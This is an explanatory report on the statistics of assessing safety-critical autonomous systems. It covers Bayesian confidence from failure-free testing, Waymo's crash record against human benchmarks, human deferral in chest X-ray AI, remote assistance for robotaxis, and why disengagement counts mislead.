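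For cars in ordinary traffic, hardly anyone could be 92% confident that there is no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues instead use confidence that the accident rate is very low, which works as an approximation for short periods. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that the cars have at most one accident in 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no accident. Any amount of accident-free driving then justifies three times as much further driving. A tester can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After those 13 vehicle-months without an accident, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

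A single accident reduces the calculated confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car supposed to have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. Later it is a flaw in the method, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents.

Staged deployment limits the harm from a wrong decision, but it requires the operator to notice trouble and stop. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose that a developer with sound engineering and a strong safety culture may launch with less statistical confidence if it accepts stricter monitoring afterwards.

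### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao allow for clustered failures by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The assessor also states how likely outcomes are to be linked in this way.

With any such doubt, further tests without a failure can eventually lower confidence in the system. The assessor in the earlier example is 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000. As tests without a failure accumulate, the worst-case confidence in that claim rises at first and then falls. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million without a failure, and the assessor has not claimed that the system is any better than that. After a million demands with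 no recorded failure, it therefore becomes more plausible that the test cases were too easy or that the checking procedure misses failures.

Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system may have no faults at all, as with a simple reactor protection system. A fault-free system would pass every test, so a long clean record would not be surprising. But confidence still levels off. If the assessor is 70% confident that the system is fault-free, confidence can reach 95% only if the prior probability of clustering is below about 3.7%. More tests of the same kind cannot raise that limit, but checking that the procedure catches known failures might.

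A few isolated failures can even increase confidence in the long run, because they show that the test can reveal failures and that one failure does not always lead to more. In some of Salako and Zhao's driverless-car examples, confidence eventually approaches certainty when a few failures occur but declines when none do.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Treating every software update as a new system is safe but wasteful, since most of the program usually stays the same. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior. The assessor then states how likely it is that the new version is no worse:

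- If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles.
- At 99%, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

A fleet the size of the one Waymo recalled in late 2025, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would cover 19 million miles in about ten days and 170 million in about three months. A developer that updates its software every month could therefore drive the 19 million miles needed at 99% before the next update, but not the 170 million needed at 80%.

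The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a very strict engineering target, but is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the evidence also supports 90% confidence that the new version meets the target, starting again takes fewer miles.

A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. After that, a record without failures suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a second city, except that it relies on the belief that the new roads are no more dangerous instead of the belief about the software.

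Before releasing an update, developers can support a claim that it is no worse than the previous version by rerunning old tests and simulating large amounts of driving. It is still hard to be 99% sure, because an update can make a car worse at one rare kind of case, as Waymo's did with school buses, and a test of average performance could easily miss that.

### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

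An assessor can assume the worst case at every step and still be too optimistic if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either accepts a driverless car's next move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a coarse log records that it failed but not which kind of failure occurred.

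They use the numbers from the RAND example for the monitor's decisions instead of miles. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions, and each kind of failure has a minimum rate of one in 10^15. As long as nothing fails, the detail in the log makes no difference. Suppose the first failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the kind of failure then needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the same limit, while one who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

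The gap arises because a good monitor might fail almost only by intervening needlessly. A missed danger would then be extremely improbable for a good monitor and would point strongly to a bad one. If the log doesn't record the kind of each failure, the calculation leaves this possibility out. If the assessor can set a floor only for all failures together, a good monitor might never miss a danger at all. One missed danger then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later success can restore it.

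Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every combination of failures the log allows and keep the lowest confidence. With two unlabelled failures, there are three combinations to check: two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. This makes the claim properly cautious, but it greatly lowers the confidence if the assessor has no separate floors. A developer would do better to record which kind each failure was, though this also takes work, because after an intervention someone must reconstruct whether the car would have been in danger without it.

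### Justifying the prior

The main objection to this approach is that the assessor needs evidence for the initial 90% confidence. In the RAND example, most of the final confidence comes from that starting figure, since the test only has to raise it from 90% to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% would not have to test the car at all.

In principle, the figure could come from a track record, if nine in ten similar systems, verified in a similar way, had met the target. But the classical method would require about 27.5 billion miles without a death to show that even one earlier car had met a target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Assessors therefore have to judge from the design, the development process, simulations and separate safety monitors. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, ask assessors to list reasons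 to doubt each claim. They acknowledge that turning those doubts into a number is still a research topic.

Like the Ariane V rocket, the early Space Shuttle software was carefully developed but turned out much worse than experts believed. Bishop and colleagues recall that it had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

Defenders of the method reply that anyone who puts a car on a public road already relies on such a belief. Stating it as a number lets others challenge it and see how much depends on it. If a critic accepts only 80% confidence in the engineering target, the required mileage rises from 69 million to 144 million. Zhao and colleagues add that developers can make a strong prior easier to defend by backing up the learned software with a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

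The calculation in this reply is sound, but it does not supply the missing evidence for cars in city traffic. Bishop and colleagues point out that dangers in that setting can be subtle and that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the particular car it supervises. The argument is much stronger for a vehicle on a farm or a closed industrial site, where a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles and an engineering target of one in 10,000 may be strict enough. With 90% prior confidence, the assessor needs about 830 miles without a failure instead of 3,000. Testing whether an earlier vehicle met the engineering target would take only 30,000 miles, so a manufacturer could build the track record needed to justify the prior.

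## What the crash record of driverless taxis shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with nobody in the driver's seat. That is close to the 275 million miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the rate RAND used for human drivers. Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, so anyone can calculate its failure rates and check how much they prove.

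### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and publishes how many fewer its own cars had, as a number and as a percentage. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the difference is 55, or 94.82%. The estimate for human drivers is therefore 55/0.9482, or about 58, and Waymo's total is three. The city rates imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

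The table gives the same calculation for Waymo's other main measures. The intervals come from the Poisson model and assume the human total is exact, which is reasonable because that total is based on billions of miles of driving.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
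| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

A count of three is compatible with any long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. A fleet averaging 8.8 would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer crashes, and one averaging 0.6 would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more. The human average of 58 is far outside that range. A fleet with that average would have about a 2 in 10^21 chance of three or fewer serious crashes.

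Luck therefore cannot explain the difference, but a counting error might. For the human total to fall within the range, Waymo would have to have overestimated that total by a factor of 6.6, or about 40 serious crashes would have to be missing from Waymo's own count.

Waymo's count of serious crashes may well be missing a few. The company relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. It counts one serious crash in the Phoenix area, but at least two might qualify. A motorcyclist died in Tempe in September 2025 after hitting the back of a Waymo, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.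 The federal report appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Even if Waymo left out both, the total would be five crashes instead of 58, which is still a reduction of 91%.

The total number of serious crashes has also stayed at three. Waymo's release for December 2025 implies three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 38, and the March 2026 figures in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) imply three where human drivers would have had 48. Missing police reports could partly explain why the total did not rise.

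Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. It had 88 of these, compared with 169 expected from human drivers. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where 404 were expected, and seven with pedestrians, where 93 were expected.

### Why the number of deaths settles nothing yet

At the human death rate that RAND used, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of driving that far without killing anyone, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of the 95% standard.

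Some crashes involving driverless taxis have been fatal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crash in the federal reports on driverless cars up to the end of 2024. *Waymo Crash Data* (2025), by the law firm DiMarco | Araujo | Montevideo, counted one death in the reports for 2025 up to 17 March, probably that of a man in San Francisco in January. In that crash, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews the more serious crashes reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 and mentions only one death, that of a motorcyclist in Tempe.

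That makes at least two deaths by June 2026. There may be more, because these reviews don't cover several months. A third followed in August. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison. In all three cases, another vehicle appears to have started the crash.

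Two deaths instead of three are too few to show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than the human rate. A count of two is compatible with any average from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's rate could be anything from a twelfth of the human rate to 2.4 times that rate.

This comparison also counts deaths in two different ways. RAND divided all road deaths by the total miles that all vehicles drove, so a death in a two-car collision counts once, against the miles of both cars. The two deaths in the Waymo crashes count in full against Waymo's miles alone, although other vehicles were involved.

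A fair comparison between driverless taxis and human drivers uses crashed vehicles per mile, which counts every vehicle in a crash. Waymo illustrates this with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would wrongly seem twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles. American police reports list an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, so the choice of unit makes a large difference.

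The human data in Teoh and colleagues' study allow a rough comparison in that unit. Drivers in four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, again excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's cars were in at least two, and a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. If Waymo drove the same distance again and the ratio held, its total would be four fatal crashes, compared with about 12 at the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would be in four or fewer less than 1% of the time. Driving that additional distance would take about 16 months at the 4 million miles a week that Alvarez reports.

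### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and leaves out freeways, where its own driverless mileage is still small. It counts every crash regardless of who caused it.

People don't report every crash to the police. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the number of reported human injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. It doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes or serious injuries, so any that human drivers had would make Waymo's reduction in those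 categories look smaller than it is.

The benchmark also has to reflect where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and one in the suburbs. If they drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, their average is 1.6. A taxi fleet that drives three-fifths of its miles there should be compared with a benchmark of 2.8, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles its taxis drive there.

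The comparison does not correct for several other conditions. The five areas have hardly any snow, so the results do not cover winter driving elsewhere. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo drives more at night, in which case the human benchmark is too low, or that its cars do relatively worse in the dark. Separating these explanations would require mileage data by hour.

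Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records omit vehicles that made no contact. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not yet allowed to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes this crash, which Understanding AI describes as one of the most dramatic in Waymo's recent reports.

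Waymo's crash record combines many versions of its software. A cautious assessor would start counting again after each update, but Waymo pools all its miles to get enough crashes to compare. Subtracting the March 2026 totals from the June totals gives a rough check on recent versions. Between April and June, Waymo had about 28 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 162, or 83% fewer, so there is no sign that safety has declined.

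This check would catch a rise in injury crashes much sooner than a rise in serious crashes alone. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo has nearly three injury crashes a week, so a statistician would probably notice within about three weeks if an update doubled that rate. Serious crashes happen only once every five months. If an update doubled their rate alone, a statistician would probably need more than three years to notice at the current mileage.

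### A separate count by IIHS

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers in a different way. They used the federal reports on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. At the time, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

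The researchers merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents. They excluded those that were off public roads, had the automation switched off, or involved no real crash. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of them.

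Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of 60 to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

This method needs no estimate of how many crashes people fail to report, but it depends on the researchers' judgement and still uses mileage figures from Waymo. To check their judgement, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest.

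Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the Austin figure as 4%. That figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate in Austin would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

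San Francisco is a better test of the benchmarks because they differ so much there. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its taxis use. Teoh and colleagues used police reports for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Waymo's taxis had a rate of 0.67 in San Francisco, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark and 47% below that of Teoh and colleagues.

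### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses which results its website displays, and in June 2025 it changed the site to concentrate on serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind (Waymo, 2025). It argued that these are the most direct measures of safety, and it still offers the data on minor crashes for download. The IIHS study includes less severe crashes and finds a smaller reduction, so readers who see only the main page may underestimate how often the cars crash.

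Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars in their Waymo crashes were empty. Six of those 31 crashes may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Empty cars therefore explain part of the reduction in injuries. They cannot explain the reduction in injured pedestrians or the 82% reduction in airbag crashes, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

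Empty miles also add traffic. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, a passenger's journey involves twice as much driving as it would in a private car. Doubling Waymo's injury crashes to allow for this gives 366, which is still 64% fewer than the 1,024 that human drivers would have had.

Some critics object that the human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than the benchmark's does not make a car safe. The comparison shows what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, not how close Waymo comes to a careful driver. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a somewhat stricter comparison, with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of those newer cars. But that group still included bad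 drivers, and nobody has good data on how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

A cautious driverless taxi might also cause crashes by braking or stopping where other drivers don't expect it. Understanding AI's review covered 78 Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, in 12 another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 someone ran into a moving Waymo. In two, nothing hit the Waymo. Fault was mixed or unclear in the other four, including one in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into that crash.

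The review found that Waymo's mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo and the car ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. But there is no sign in the overall rates that Waymo's caution causes more rear-end crashes than it prevents. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars. With only 13 such crashes, chance could just about explain that difference, but Waymo's larger sample also has 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

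### Other operators

No other operator publishes enough data for a fair comparison. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample but did not release the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its vehicles were likely the main contributor in 22% of these crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but these percentages do not measure how often either company's cars crashed.

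Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. But Tesla removes crash descriptions from its public reports, and its fleet is much smaller than Waymo's. Over the same months Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported five injury crashes, some with a safety driver on board.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. That is enough for a useful comparison, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes.

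### One fault in every car

Crash rates miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo issued a recall because its taxis had illegally passed school buses, but there were no recorded collisions. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. There would then be a 98% chance that the 19 violations in Austin injured nobody, leaving the number of injury crashes the same as it would have been without the fault.

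Other faults have recurred in the same way. In 2024 NHTSA investigated 22 incidents that included possible traffic violations and collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, according to TechYes' *Waymo nhtsa investigation crash wrong side road*. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo cars reportedly entered closed or active freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver*. When software misreads a construction sign, every car running that software may make the same mistake.

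The cars can also cause harm without crashing. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must report. A full safety record would separately count blocked emergency vehicles, illegal passes and similar events, and include how often the cars encountered each situation.

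Shared faults also undermine the Poisson calculation, which assumes that crashes happen independently. Consider two fleets that both average three serious crashes per 271 million miles. In the first, the crashes happen one at a time. In the second, a shared fault causes 30 crashes together about once every 2.7 billion miles. The second fleet has a 90% chance of driving its first 271 million miles without a serious crash, which would make it look safer than the first even though their average crash rates are the same.

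An outside event can trigger the same fault in many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic, partly because so many sent remote staff confirmation requests at the same time, and the company suspended its service. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes.

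Miles are the wrong measure of exposure for failures that affect the whole fleet at once. A thousand cars in the same power cut provide only one test of how the fleet copes. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. If no fleet-wide failure has seriously injured anyone in the roughly six years since, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one such failure every two years. Even that bound is optimistic, because Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in all of 2020, and it now drives more than that in half a day.

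## Failures hidden by human help

Waymo's cars can get advice from a person, so their crash record doesn't show how often they would crash without that help. The same problem applies to any system that defers its hard cases to people. A fully automated version would have to handle those cases too, and they are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

### Coverage and error on the cases kept

A system that defers usually gives each answer a confidence score and keeps the case only if the score reaches a threshold. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) pairs coverage with the probability that the system's answer is wrong on a case it keeps.

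Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself. If higher scores go with more accurate answers, it also lowers the error rate on those cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) moves the threshold from 0 to 1 and plots the error rate against coverage, which produces a risk–coverage curve. The best point on the curve depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a human review. If it is 100 times as bad, Chow's rule says the system should defer whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds one in 100.

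Suppose a system receives 100,000 cases, keeps 90% of them and gets 0.1% of those wrong. It makes 90 errors in 90,000 cases. If r is the error rate it would have on the other 10,000, its error rate under full automation is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × r

| Error rate on the deferred cases | Total errors | Error rate under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 590 | 0.59% |
| 20% | 2,090 | 2.09% |
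| 100% | 10,090 | 10.09% |

The two published figures, 90% and 0.1%, are consistent with every row. The lowest row is unlikely. The highest row is also unlikely, because the system deferred these cases when it was unsure of them.

The service as a whole has another failure rate. If people get 2% of the deferred cases wrong, they add 200 errors to the software's 90, and the service fails on 0.29% of cases. Deferral also doesn't catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence. If a camera system classifies a child in a costume as not a person, and does so with high confidence, it won't defer the case to a human.

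### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

Several companies sell software that picks out normal chest X-rays. If a hospital lets the software work autonomously, it reports those scans itself and leaves the rest to radiologists. The dangerous error is clearing an abnormal scan. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received the first European approval for this use, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). British law still requires a human to sign every report.

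In 2023, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial program on chest X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. Three chest radiologists provided the reference diagnosis, labelling 1,100 X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The program classified 130 X-rays as normal, but 10 of these were abnormal, including one that was critically abnormal.

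The program caught 99.1% of the abnormal scans, with a 95% interval of 98.3 to 99.6%. But it cleared only 8.5% of all scans, and 7.7% of those it cleared were abnormal, with an interval of about 4 to 14%. It didn't clear 309 of the 429 normal scans. If the hospitals had treated every scan it didn't clear as abnormal, the program would have been wrong about 21% of the patients, and doctors still wouldn't have known what was wrong with the patients whose scans were abnormal.

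The hospitals' original reports caught 72.3% of the abnormal scans and 93.5% of the critical ones. This comparison makes the program look better than it is, because the program flagged 72% of normal scans, and a radiologist who did the same would also miss very little.

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a later study in which Plesner's group measured the trade-off between coverage and error on another 1,961 Danish scans. Radiologists judged 730 of them unremarkable. When the program was set to catch 99.9% of the remarkable scans, it correctly cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones, and when it was set to catch 98%, it correctly cleared 52.7%. These figures imply that coverage rose from about 9% to 21% of all scans, while the number of remarkable scans wrongly cleared rose from about one to 25. The program made fewer critical misses than there were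 in the original reports, but its mistakes were more severe on average, which Plesner thinks is because radiologists take the patient's circumstances into account.

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a program for a year at five British hospital sites, processing scans as they arrived. This was a silent trial, so the program's answers did not affect anyone's care. It cleared 12,422 of 63,083 scans (20%). Language software sorted the ordinary hospital reports into normal or abnormal to provide the reference diagnosis. About 6% of the cleared scans had reports labelled abnormal. Experts then reviewed the disagreements, leaving out 412 labelling errors by the language software, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

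Storey and colleagues report a significant-miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 misses in 63,083 scans. That is the risk to an average patient if radiologists read every scan the program doesn't clear. The error rate for the program's own decisions is 31 misses in the 12,422 scans it cleared, or 0.25%, with an interval of 0.17% to 0.35%.

*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), an earlier British study, covered a program that cleared roughly 935 scans. Auditors judged none of the program's 36 errors clinically significant. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, so it could not rule out the rate that Storey and colleagues found. In a larger comparison with past reports in Birmingham, Oxipit's program made 15 significant errors among 9,821 cleared scans, or 0.15%, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial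 AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The interval for that rate is 0.09 to 0.25%.

The error on cleared scans also depends heavily on who gets scanned. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) collects or reconstructs the counts from 11 studies. The table uses its counts for four of those studies.

| Setting | Scans | Coverage | Share of cleared scans that were abnormal (95% interval) | Share of abnormal scans cleared |
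|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% (4 to 14%) | 0.9% |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 5.0% (4.5 to 5.6%) | 2.4% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.080% (0.074 to 0.086%) | 3.8% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.100% (0.094 to 0.106%) | 33% |

The visa program wrongly cleared four times as large a share of abnormal scans as the Danish program did. Yet the scans it cleared were about a hundredth as likely to be abnormal, because only 1.5% of the visa applicants had an abnormal scan, compared with 72% of the Danish patients. A hospital that bought the visa program for its 0.08% error rate could therefore see a much higher rate if abnormal scans are more common among its own patients.

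The Indian program had 99.8% coverage and a 0.1% error rate but still missed a third of the abnormal scans. Labeling every scan normal would have produced an error rate of only 0.3%.

The largest study under live conditions took place in Moscow, at the centre where Vasilev and colleagues work. The program cleared 54.8% of 575,549 scans, and 290 of the cleared scans, or 0.09%, were abnormal. According to the review, the program caught 99.9% of abnormal scans and raised no false alarms. But those figures imply that 45% of the scans were abnormal, while the review gives the usual share as 1 to 20%. Most likely, they count every deferred scan as abnormal, which would make the 99.9% a poor measure of how many abnormal scans the program catches.

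### When the checker makes the same mistake

Storey and colleagues sent their experts only the scans on which the program and the hospital report disagreed. The experts did not review the roughly 11,700 scans that were normal according to both. If one in 1,000 of those scans hid a significant finding, the program had about 12 more misses, for a total of 43 instead of 31. If one in 100 did, the total was nearly 150.

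The program and the human reader sometimes miss the same finding. One of the Danish patients, a 49-year-old woman, had a faintly visible rib fracture that the program missed at every threshold and the original report missed too. A study that reviewed only disagreements would have counted her scan as correctly read. Most of the misses in the British trial were subtle or overlapping lesions, which are hard for people as well, so it would be wrong to assume that the two readers err independently.

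Researchers can limit this problem by having independent experts read a random sample of the scans on which the program and the report agree. If they read 3,000 and find nothing significant, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12 hidden misses among the 11,700. This assumes the experts catch every significant finding that the program and the report both missed. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to about 24.

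Nash and colleagues also recommend random audits after deployment. Hospitals normally check quality by looking for discrepancies between readers, but when software reports a scan alone, there is no second reader to disagree with it.

In everyday use, the checker may also see the machine's answer and go along with it. A silent trial can't measure this influence because it hides the answer from the checker. Nash and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms may bias radiologists, and that removing the normal scans leaves them with a more tiring list of difficult ones. In the example of 100,000 cases, raising the human error rate on deferred cases from 2% to 3% in this way would add 100 errors, more than the software makes on all the cases it keeps.

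### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless car can request human help in an ambiguous situation, such as an odd road closure. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that remote staff "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", as SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports. Senator Edward Markey had asked seven companies for details that month. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice. Waymo replied that its agents' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agents do not watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their suggestions. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

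Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 human agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked.

We can infer little from this ratio about how often the cars need help. If each request took half a minute and the agents never paused, they could answer one for every three miles the cars drive. If the agents were busy a tenth of the time, they would answer one every 28 miles.

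All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their cars request remote help, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argues that the number of requests is immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey also asked how often human input changes a car's plan. That figure is much closer to what an outsider needs to know, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

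Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Because this is a share of interactions rather than a rate per mile, it would also have fallen if other kinds of requests had increased.

The companies assured Markey that their cars would not act on unsafe advice, but his office cites a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin after an agent gave it a wrong answer. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a factual question that it sent to an agent because its own assessment was uncertain.

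### Why disengagement counts were a poor measure

California used to require companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the automation switched off or the safety driver took over. Journalists and investors often divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked companies by the result.

The number of disengagements, or times the driver takes over, depends as much on the driver as on the software. Suppose two companies each test an identical car over the same distance, and each car makes five mistakes that would cause a crash if the driver didn't step in. One company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so 100 times and prevent all five crashes. The other tells its drivers to wait. They take over ten times and prevent four of the crashes, so this company reports a tenth as many disengagements even though its car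 crashed once.

A company could also improve its figure by testing on easy streets, and the count mixed dangerous errors with routine events, such as a driver switching the system off at the end of a test.

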